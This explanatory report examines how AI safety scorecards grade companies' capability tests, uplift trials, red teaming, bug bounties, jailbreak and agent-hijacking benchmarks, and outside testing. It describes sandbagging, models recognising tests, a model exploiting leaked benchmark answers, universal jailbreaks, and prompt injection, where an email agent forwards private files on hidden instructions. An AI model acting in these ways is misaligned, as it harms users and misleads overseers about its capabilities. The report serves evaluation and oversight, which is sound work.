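Testers can get very different scores from the same model. Suppose a model refuses on 80% of its attempts and finds the flaw in a program on half of the rest. A tester who makes one attempt per program will report a success rate of about 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

Now suppose the tester makes twelve attempts and counts a program as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹² or about 72%. Turning refusals off raises the score even further:

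| | One attempt | Twelve attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on | 10% | 72% |
| Refusals off | 50% | More than 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Models often fail repeatedly on the same program, so extra attempts usually help less than calculated. They also help only users who can tell when an attempt has worked. A hacker knows almost immediately whether an attack worked, but a novice following bad advice in a laboratory may not find out for days.

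OpenAI used the twelve-attempt method on a set of hacking challenges for GPT-5.5. Meta reported results for one to 30 attempts per challenge. Anthropic ran ten trials per challenge on one benchmark but reported the success rate of a single attempt. A reader who compared the companies' headline percentages without noticing these differences could easily rank the models wrongly.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Meta and xAI tested versions of their models that don't refuse requests, in at least some areas, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions that refuse less. The institute lists no such version for Google DeepMind. It lists no other method of drawing out a model's capabilities for xAI, and no method at all for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

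Even the detailed reports have gaps. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7's hacking ability at the default effort level with extended thinking off, although it gave the model a tool for reasoning between steps. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and described the results as a lower bound on what Muse Spark could do.

The same problem arises when a company sells a model in several settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computing. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could change the risk. That change could be large wherever many parallel attempts work better than one.

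### What a saturated test can't show

Cybench is a benchmark of hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic uses 35 of the exercises and ran each one ten times with Opus 4.7, which succeeded in 96% of its attempts. The next model could be much better at hacking and still gain only four percentage points. Anthropic acknowledged that recent models have saturated nearly all tests of this kind, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 also saturated OpenAI's set of hacking exercises.

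A saturated test shows that a model can do what is on the test, but not how much more it can do. The result therefore can't support an argument that the model falls below a threshold set above the test's difficulty.

Saturation is sometimes harder to see. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the VCT with one correct choice per question. On that version, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder version, which required them to pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden real progress, even though 59% looks far from the maximum score.

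Companies respond by writing harder tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as well as the Firefox test. In ExploitGym, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Harder tests show differences between models again, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. For this reason, Anthropic kept the tests it had used for Mythos Preview when it assessed Opus 4.7.

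### An uplift trial with 153 novices

A model's good scores on written questions don't show whether a person could use its answers in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety filters.

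For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They weren't taught the techniques and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

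Four people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet only, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

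The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the result that models don't help.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps across the tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So models from mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest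 advantage, and a very large one looks unlikely.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used models more did not do better at cell culture. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so a better-trained group might have got more out of the same models. The trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

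### No trial for any graded flagship

The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine graded models, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Some of the companies had run trials before. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, one of which tested whether PhD-level experts could work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since its GPT-5 system card. Google DeepMind pointed to preliminary results from Panoplia Laboratories, which tested novices with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. As described, this trial closely resembles the one by Hong and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund both, so they may be the same trial.

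Trials are slow and expensive. The 153 novices spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the paper came out six months after they finished. Two of the companies released new models while the trial was running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. An eight-week trial that began when Opus 4.8 was released would have ended just as Opus 5 came out.

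A trial of an older model still has some value. If it finds substantial uplift, a stronger model probably gives at least as much, though a finding of little uplift is much weaker evidence about the successor. Scorecard publishers could ask companies to repeat trials at fixed intervals rather than for every model, which would at least show the trend in uplift.

### From a low score to a release

A test score below a company's threshold supports the claim that a model is safe to release only if the test resembles the dangerous task, the testers got the model's best performance, and the company had a good reason for choosing that threshold. The company also has to release the same version it tested. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests, though it described all the changes.

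Readers need a lot of detail to check a company's dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover, for example, the exact version of the model, the number of questions, how human experts performed, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the company can show it to an outside body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM applies only to reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a bad test if it described the test fully.

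Reed and colleagues used STREAM to check three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, at least one report fully met each of eight, at least one partly met each of another eight, and none met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

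The missing details can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, also had a site on companies' safety claims, AISafetyClaims.org. The Future of Life Institute names the site as an inspiration for its index, but he last updated it on 1 September 2025, before companies released the models that the institute graded.

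The most important condition STREAM covers may be the one about proving a conclusion wrong. Without it, a company can look at a high score, decide the test was too easy, and reach the conclusion it would have reached anyway. OpenAI improved on this by setting thresholds for GPT-5.5 in advance. Hong and colleagues went further and publicly registered their main outcome before the trial, so they couldn't later present cell culture as the main result.

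The trial also makes it harder to tell whether a benchmark score is too high or too low. Benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a novice, who can't spot its mistakes. An expert can discard the bad answers and use the good ones, so the same score could understate how much the model helps them.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, which would make a measurement of its tendency to deceive unreliable. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. More computing time and more attempts don't solve sandbagging, because the model could underperform on every attempt.

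Google DeepMind ran eleven tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro's situational awareness, or how well it understands its own circumstances. The model did better than its predecessor, though inconsistently. The company also ran automatic checks for sandbagging in every risk area, and staff read transcripts of the AI research and misalignment tests for signs that the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and other deception. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed substantially more risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models, which is reassuring only if those models were safe.

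A model can also distort a score by finding leaked answers. In a correction to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reported that it had used a better detection method and found eleven unintended solutions on a web-browsing benchmark. No one had noticed them before Anthropic published the original score. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

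### System cards since June 2026

The leading companies have published many system cards since the cut-off for the July index, and Anthropic's strongest models have become harder to judge. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which a reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" would not learn.

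By September, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which it again placed below CB-2 after expert red teaming. The model had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise missed. Anthropic still restricted access to some biology research abilities, so it no longer waits for a model to cross the threshold before applying its strongest biology safeguards.

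Anthropic's decision on automated AI research is easier to check for Opus 5.5 than it was for Opus 4.7, when outsiders had mostly an official's impression to go on. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can't see the problems and may doubt the 85% figure, but they can now say what result would count against Anthropic's conclusion.

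Anthropic often judges its other models by comparing them with its leading one. It argued that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not cross the company's higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 had not crossed them and was more capable on most tests. It made a similar argument for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and used only automated tests to check that model's biology skills. This approach saves a lot of work, but any mistake about the leading model carries over to the others. Overall comparisons can also hide particular strengths. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though Anthropic noted that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

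The biggest change in Anthropic's assessment of misalignment came in August, when the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It did so because newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because of capability tests.

OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cybersecurity, but judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement. It also trained GPT-5.5 further in biology to make a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI reran the biology tests and found that the new model met the High threshold but not the Critical one. It published no new results in areas where it thought the model's abilities matched GPT-5.5's, so the evidence for a single model can be spread over several documents. For example, the entry for GPT-6.1 Terra on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page is an addendum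 to the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

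## How do scorecards judge red teaming and bug bounties?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta rely on safeguards to stop their models from helping people with biological or chemical weapons. Someone has to try to defeat the safeguards to find out whether they work. Companies call this red teaming, but they also use the term for two other activities, and scorecards grade the three in different places.

### Three activities with one name

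Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, sets up three red teams. The first consists of virologists who question a helpful-only version of Heron and judge how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon. Anthropic's expert red teaming of Opus 4.7 worked this way. The virologists don't have to get around any safeguards, because this version doesn't refuse.

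The second team gets the version the public will use and tries to extract the same answers despite its refusals and filters. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

The third team gets no list of risks. Its members use Heron for several weeks and report whatever worries them. They might notice that Heron is very good at talking lonely users into lending money, a risk nobody at the company had thought to test for.

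The virologists' and jailbreakers' results are hard to interpret separately. If Heron has little knowledge that would help with a weapon, a jailbreak does limited harm in biology. If it has a great deal, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards, and a failed attempt to break them is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were skilled and persistent. A company that says it has "red teamed the model for biology" could mean either kind of testing.

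Since the FLI Index has no single indicator for red teaming, the evidence ends up in several places:

| Activity | FLI Index | SaferAI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts probe what the model knows | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | Criteria on how the company evaluates capabilities |
| Attackers try to defeat the safeguards | Pre-deployment External Safety Testing; Bug Bounties; benchmarks in Current Harms | Criterion on proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient |
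| Testers search for risks nobody listed | Risk Identification, in the Safety Frameworks domain | Criterion on open-ended red teaming |

The FLI Index has no obvious category for attacks by a company's own staff on its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recorded some of this work, such as OpenAI's tests of its biology safeguards, among the evidence on dangerous capabilities. Attacks by outsiders are easier to categorize. Meta had Scale AI test whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests and Handshake AI test whether it resisted jailbreaks, and the institute listed both firms under external testing.

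SaferAI checks whether a company's safety framework includes proof that its safeguards meet the standard the company has set. Stelling and colleagues mention the success rate of jailbreaks as one possible measure. None of the twelve frameworks they studied scored above 25% on this proof, and those of G42, Magic and Cohere scored zero. Several companies scored higher for describing their safeguards, up to 50%, than for explaining how they would know that the safeguards work.

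### The search for risks nobody listed

A company that tests only for the risks on its list will miss any risk that isn't on it. SaferAI therefore has a criterion on open-ended red teaming. In July 2025 the criterion had five parts, two for the company's own team and three for outsiders. The Future of Life Institute reproduced the scores:

| What SaferAI looked for in the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
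|---|---|---|
| Own team: adequate method, including resources, time and access to the model | 0% | 0% |
| Own team: expertise to spot hazards | 10% | 0% |
| Outside team: expertise to spot hazards | 0% | 0% |
| Outside team: adequate resources, time and access | 10% | 0% |
| Outside team: a promise not to interfere with its findings | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's overall 3% came from the two scores of 10%. Method counted for much more than expertise in the score for a company's own team. This makes sense, because even an expert virologist is unlikely to discover much in one afternoon with the public version of a model.

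Stelling and colleagues later scored twelve frameworks on a shorter version of the criterion, with one score for the company's own team and one for outsiders. To do well on the first, a company has to commit to a dedicated process for finding unknown risks before it releases a frontier model. These can be entirely new kinds of risk or changes in familiar ones. For instance, a model that can take in much more text at once may get better at tasks it was never trained on, so an old assessment could understate the risk.

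Amazon scored 10%, G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each, and the other nine companies scored zero. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process meant to find them. OpenAI's score fell from 3% to zero, though the new version of the criterion could easily explain such a small change. The FLI Index does not include Amazon, G42 or NVIDIA.

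A company can plan for discoveries it can't predict. It can promise to give a red team of a certain size a certain number of weeks with the model, and say who will hear the team's findings before the release.

Some companies promise to do more to find new risks after release than before it. Meta scored 63% on monitoring for new risks after release, and G42 and Cohere scored 25% each. The best score for the search before release was Amazon's 10%. Monitoring after release can help because millions of users will try things that no red team would. But the public may be exposed to a risk before the company finds it, and a company that has published its model's weights can't take them back.

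The company also has to act on what the red team finds, which can mean revising its risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system's abilities could end in harm. Suppose Heron's makers assume that a criminal would have to get past its refusals to learn anything useful, but the red team gets most of the same help by asking a series of ordinary questions. Blocking those questions would fix only that example. Because the assumption was wrong, the company should revise the risk model and reconsider which safeguards it needs.

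According to Stelling and colleagues, no company commits to feeding red-team findings into its risk models. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero on this criterion, and NVIDIA scored 10%. In July 2025, SaferAI gave 10% to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and zero to xAI. The later study gave all five zero. It isn't clear whether the four whose scores fell had removed a passing mention of the practice or SaferAI read the frameworks more strictly. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so companies that have since rewritten their frameworks may now score differently.

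SaferAI reads only the frameworks, so its scores of zero don't account for work such as the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended cybersecurity testing of Opus 4.7, which the Future of Life Institute lists in its evidence. But Anthropic wouldn't learn much from that testing about risks outside cybersecurity.

### What the bug bounties pay for

Software companies have long used bug bounties to find security holes. The FLI Index has an indicator on bounties that focuses on how the model behaves, which includes jailbreaks, manipulation of the model through its inputs, and the extraction of private data. It gives less attention to conventional software bugs, such as a faulty login page. The Future of Life Institute found five companies with a programme:

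| Company | What it pays for | Highest reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks of its biology safeguards; security flaws | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Members of a private programme | Non-disclosure agreement; members may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | People who were invited or whose application succeeded | Non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and messages |
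| Google | Security flaws and abuse in its AI products | $20,000 | Almost anyone | Finder chooses when to publish, but should give notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in Meta AI | $30,000 | Anyone | Finder gives Meta reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws; model behaviour excluded | $20,000 | Users of the bounty platform HackerOne | Finder keeps quiet until xAI closes the report |

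The institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The top bug bounty rewards at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly close, but they are for very different things. A researcher who found a way to make Grok explain something dangerous would get nothing from xAI, whose programme explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for a similar discovery in biology. A scorecard that gave a point for having a bug bounty would give all three companies the same credit.

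Google's programme covers many products and pays the most for "rogue actions" in its flagship ones. In a rogue action, an attacker makes an AI product do something its user didn't ask for. Google multiplies the reward by between 0.8 and 1.2 depending on the quality of the report, so a badly written report of a $20,000 flaw would earn $16,000.

The institute contradicts itself about Meta. In the summary of the July 2026 index, it praised Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". In the grading sheet, it wrote that the programme for Meta AI is restricted to privacy or security issues, such as extracting training data. The narrower description is probably right, because the sheet gives the rules in detail and nothing in it supports the praise. Training data extraction fits the institute's definition of the indicator, but has little to do with catastrophic risks such as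 biological weapons. Meta also hadn't updated the programme since it released Muse Spark. The reviewers worked from the grading sheets, so the error didn't necessarily raise Meta's D+ for Risk Assessment.

### What a universal jailbreak is worth

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. Companies pay the most for it because making a weapon takes many steps, and a criminal who gets past the safeguards only once may learn just one fact.

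OpenAI required a winning method to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its test questions. Suppose a jailbreak works on any given question 80% of the time, and that success on one question doesn't affect the others. The chance of clearing all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So a method that works four times out of five would usually fail to win the main prize on a single run, although OpenAI could give it a smaller reward. A patient criminal could repeat the questions that failed. The model could therefore still have serious weaknesses even if nobody wins.

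An unclaimed prize also means little unless the company says how many people tried and for how long. OpenAI's programme ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers graded the programme before it had ended and could judge its rules but not its result.

Few results are available, although the institute's indicator covers whether companies publish them. The grading sheet doesn't give the number of jailbreaks found for any company. xAI came closest by breaking down its rewards by severity, with 10% in the critical category, but these were for ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks. xAI also gave the most specific response times. It usually assessed a report within about a day and resolved it within about three weeks. The institute found no timetable for Anthropic or OpenAI, and only a promise of a "sensible timeframe" from Google.

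Companies have a good reason for secrecy, because someone could use a working biology jailbreak to cause harm, particularly before the company has fixed it. But a non-disclosure agreement can also keep the public from learning that the company never fixed the jailbreak, or that people broke the safeguards within an hour. Companies could avoid most of the risk of misuse and still inform the public by publishing how many people took part, how many succeeded, how long they needed and how soon a fix followed, without describing any method.

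### Do the reporting channels work?

A scorecard can send companies a report and see how they respond, instead of relying on what they write about their programmes. In February 2024, one person read the procedures of sixteen companies that had made promises to the US or UK government about receiving reports of flaws, and sent them test reports. The test covered both ordinary security flaws and flaws in models.

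Google and NVIDIA scored 20 out of 20. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 18, Meta 14, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 12. Stability AI, which makes image generators, came last with one point. A company could have earned 17 points, enough for fifth place, by listing an email address and answering the messages it received. The companies generally handled security flaws better than flaws in models, and did better overall when they used one process for both.

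These scores are more than two years old and don't show how the companies perform now. The method is still useful because it can reveal a channel that looks adequate in a written policy but doesn't work. Repeating it would also take little effort, unlike applying most testing criteria.

The promises themselves gave companies a lot of leeway. The American version let a company either offer rewards for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour or include its AI systems in an existing bounty programme. A programme like Meta's would satisfy the second option without paying for jailbreaks.

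### Two benchmarks for attacks

Benchmarks can measure some of the outcome of red teaming and bug bounties, which is how well a model resists attack. The FLI Index includes several in its Current Harms domain, and two are directly relevant to red teaming.

HarmBench measures how well jailbreaking techniques work. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combined it with four other tests, on discrimination, plainly harmful requests, borderline requests, and prompts from earlier red teaming. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Other AI models judge most of the answers, so some judgements will be wrong.

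The second is Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark on a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. Lower scores are better. It tests agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It covers malicious use and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, explain that an agent may fail to tell its user's request apart from text it finds elsewhere. For example, an assistant sorting a user's email might open a message containing instructions to forward private files, and follow them.

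The table gives the results for both, with the November 2025 HarmBench scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025) for comparison. A dash means no score was available.

| Company | HarmBench, Nov 2025 | HarmBench, May 2026 | Agent Red Teaming, May 2026 (lower is better) | Risk Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.99 | 41.5 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 0.92 | 0.94 | 44.5 | C+ |
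| Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 0.87 | 68.0 | C+ |
| Meta | 0.66 | – | – | D+ |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.91 | 90.1 | D- |
| Z.ai | – | 0.80 | 75.8 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.68 | 90.9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.99 | – | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.47 | 90.9 | F |

Seven companies have a score on both benchmarks in May 2026. The benchmarks rank six of them in the same order, though DeepSeek and Mistral are almost level on the second. The exception is xAI, whose Grok 4.3 scores 0.91 on HarmBench, close to Claude's score, but does about as badly as Mistral on the agent benchmark.

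The two benchmarks call for different skills. HarmBench requires a model to recognise and refuse disguised harmful requests. The other tests agents, whose actions can be ordinary, such as forwarding a file, and harmful only because of who asked for them. A model could learn to refuse dangerous questions reliably and still obey a stranger's instructions in an email. xAI may have worked harder on refusals than on agents, since Grok's HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.91 in about seven months. xAI's bug bounty also offers outsiders no reward for showing how to hijack Grok.

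OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best score on the agent benchmark, but its 41.5 was still far from zero. That result should be more relevant than a HarmBench score of 0.99 to anyone who gives an agent access to email or a bank account.

An agent's safety also depends on the system around it. The same model is safer if it can only read files than if it can also send them, and the company that builds the product often decides what the agent can do. Simons and colleagues therefore propose assessing companies that deploy agents, even if they don't train models, and count aggressive red teaming as one way for these companies to reduce risks to others. They tried their approach on Microsoft's public documents.

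### An F with a score of 0.99

Alibaba Cloud got an F for Risk Assessment even though its Qwen model scored 0.99 on HarmBench, level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of every other model in the index. Qwen also scored 0.97 on the test of borderline requests, which can identify models that refuse harmless questions, so its HarmBench score didn't come from refusing everything.

The F is compatible with the HarmBench result because it reflects the lack of published tests. HarmBench measures how often known jailbreaks work on the model, not whether Alibaba Cloud knows what someone could do with Qwen after getting past its refusals. The two results also concern different versions, since the reviewers had evidence on Qwen 3.5 Max and the benchmark used a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max.

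The same preview did worse on a test by the Center for AI Safety, which asked models expert-level virology questions that they should refuse because the answers could be misused. Qwen scored 99.5. The institute calls this a refusal rate, but averages it with other scores on which lower is better, so it presumably means that Qwen answered nearly everything. A question about a failed laboratory procedure looks much more innocent than the plainly harmful requests in many safety tests, so a model can refuse nearly all of those requests and still answer most dangerous questions that sound innocent.

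Another weakness of fixed benchmarks is that they send the same prompts every time, whereas a human attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. The red-teaming part of HELM Safety has 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* marks it as saturated. Every model listed there scored between 0.89 and 0.99, including Mistral's, which scored 0.90 on this test but only 0.47 on HarmBench.

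Averages can mislead too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 0.87 on HELM Safety is correct only if its zero on the discrimination test is left out. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. The discrimination test is multiple-choice, so a zero probably means that something went wrong with the test. For readers interested in jailbreaks, the HarmBench score is more useful than the average.

One of the index's reviewers thought passing such benchmarks amounted to "basic functionality". The institute itself treats benchmark results as a minimum. They may still be more useful than a risk assessment grade to a customer choosing a chatbot today, because they describe the product. They are less useful for predicting how the next model will behave, because a company without a good testing process may not notice if that model gets worse. Grok's HarmBench score more than doubled between two editions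 of the index, while xAI's Risk Assessment grade slipped from D to D-.

### Models anyone can modify

Mistral had the lowest HarmBench score and the lowest overall grade. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use the models decide how to adapt and deploy them.

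This is a fair point about HarmBench, which tests the model without the filters a business might add. A bank could put Mistral's model behind strict controls and have a safer product than the score suggests. But criminals can also modify a model they have downloaded, by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all released the weights of their frontier models without safeguards that resist such tampering. Even a good HarmBench score is therefore little guide to what a determined attacker could get from these models.

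Red teaming and bounties also work differently for open models. If an outsider finds a jailbreak in Claude, Anthropic can change the safeguards for every user at once. Mistral could fix its next model and warn its customers, but copies people have already downloaded would keep the flaw. Finding flaws before release is therefore more important for open models. All three companies that publish their frontier weights are among the four without a public bounty programme.

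## How do scorecards judge outside testing and its independence?

The company decides which outsiders get access to its model before release and on what terms. The FLI Index has one indicator for outsiders who test the model, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, and another for outsiders who check the company's own tests, *Independent Review of Safety Evaluations*.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, reports that Heron solved 20% of a set of hacking exercises. An outside tester might run Heron on a practice network and report how far it got. An independent reviewer would go through the logs of the company's own test, and might discover that Heron's tools had crashed in half of the attempts. If all of those attempts failed, Heron's success rate with working tools was 40%. The outside tester might never learn that the company's figure was too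 low, even after doing excellent work.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found outside testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but no evidence of any at the other five companies. Its staff wrote "Not Mentioned" for independent review at all nine.

### Do METR's reviews count?

Under the institute's definition of independent review, the reviewers verify that the company reported its tests accurately and followed its own process. They also judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. The institute asks who the reviewers are, what conflicts of interest they have, how much of the data they saw and whether they published their findings unredacted.

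METR had done some of this work before the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that assessed the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR had also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, in October 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI's methodology for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

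These reviews fit the definition's part about interpretation well but its part about accuracy less well, because a reviewer who works from documents and a company's answers could miss an error like Heron's crashed tools. They also covered earlier models than those the institute graded, so "Not Mentioned" is defensible for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

But the institute's staff were inconsistent. They noted in the row on uplift trials that Anthropic had run trials for Opus 4.6, though it ran none for Opus 4.7, but they left METR's reviews of the risks from Opus 4.6 out of the row on independent review. Elsewhere in the same edition, the institute credits Anthropic's safety framework for providing for external reviews of risk reports. Anthropic probably deserved partial credit for independent review, and OpenAI perhaps a little.

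Meta's case is also borderline. It hired Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design to help with its biosecurity work, including experiment design and "the interpretation and validation of evaluation results". This validation may not be independent, because a firm that helped design a test has a reason not to find fault with it.

### Who tested the models

Most of the detail on outside testing comes from the companies' survey answers. The table combines those answers with what the institute's staff found in system cards.

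| | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta: Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
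| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer | No answer |
| Least restricted version | Helpful-only | Safety filters off | Unreleased version; level of restriction unclear | Helpful-only |
| Usage limits | Above the public limits, but capped | Above the public limits, but capped | No answer | Above the public limits, but capped |
| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | No answer | No answer |
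| Publication | Prior approval for pre-release results | Company publishes a summary | Testers may publish after company review | No answer |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking ability. An organisation called Irregular tests models' hacking skills. The same few organisations recur. Apollo Research, for example, worked for three of the four companies. METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the staff and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

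The institute judges the independence of outside testers on four dimensions: institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy (who chooses the method), access autonomy and publication freedom.

### Affiliation and payment

Affiliation covers ties such as shared ownership, board seats and income. Suppose a small laboratory gets 60% of its income from testing for Heron's developer, under a contract that pays the same whatever the laboratory finds. The laboratory still knows that if an awkward finding delays Heron's release, the developer can hire someone else to test the next model.

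OpenAI gave the most detail here. It said that the UK and US government institutes and METR had no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no governance ties, which implies that it pays them or that they depend on its business in some other way. The survey had asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties, so by OpenAI's own account, some of the testers it named may not have qualified. OpenAI also gives all its testers free use of its models for their work, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive.

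Google DeepMind pays its testers and checks their governance and commercial ties before hiring them, but it didn't publish the results. Both companies said that payment never depends on what the testers conclude. This policy rules out bonuses for favorable findings, but testers may still hope to be hired again.

The institute recorded no information on financial or governance ties for Anthropic or Meta. Anthropic's only named tester was a government institute, which has less reason to worry about losing a customer. Yet one of the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for its "minimal external footprint". OpenAI had many testers, with more mixed ties, and the indicator's definition doesn't make clear which approach is better.

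### Choice of method

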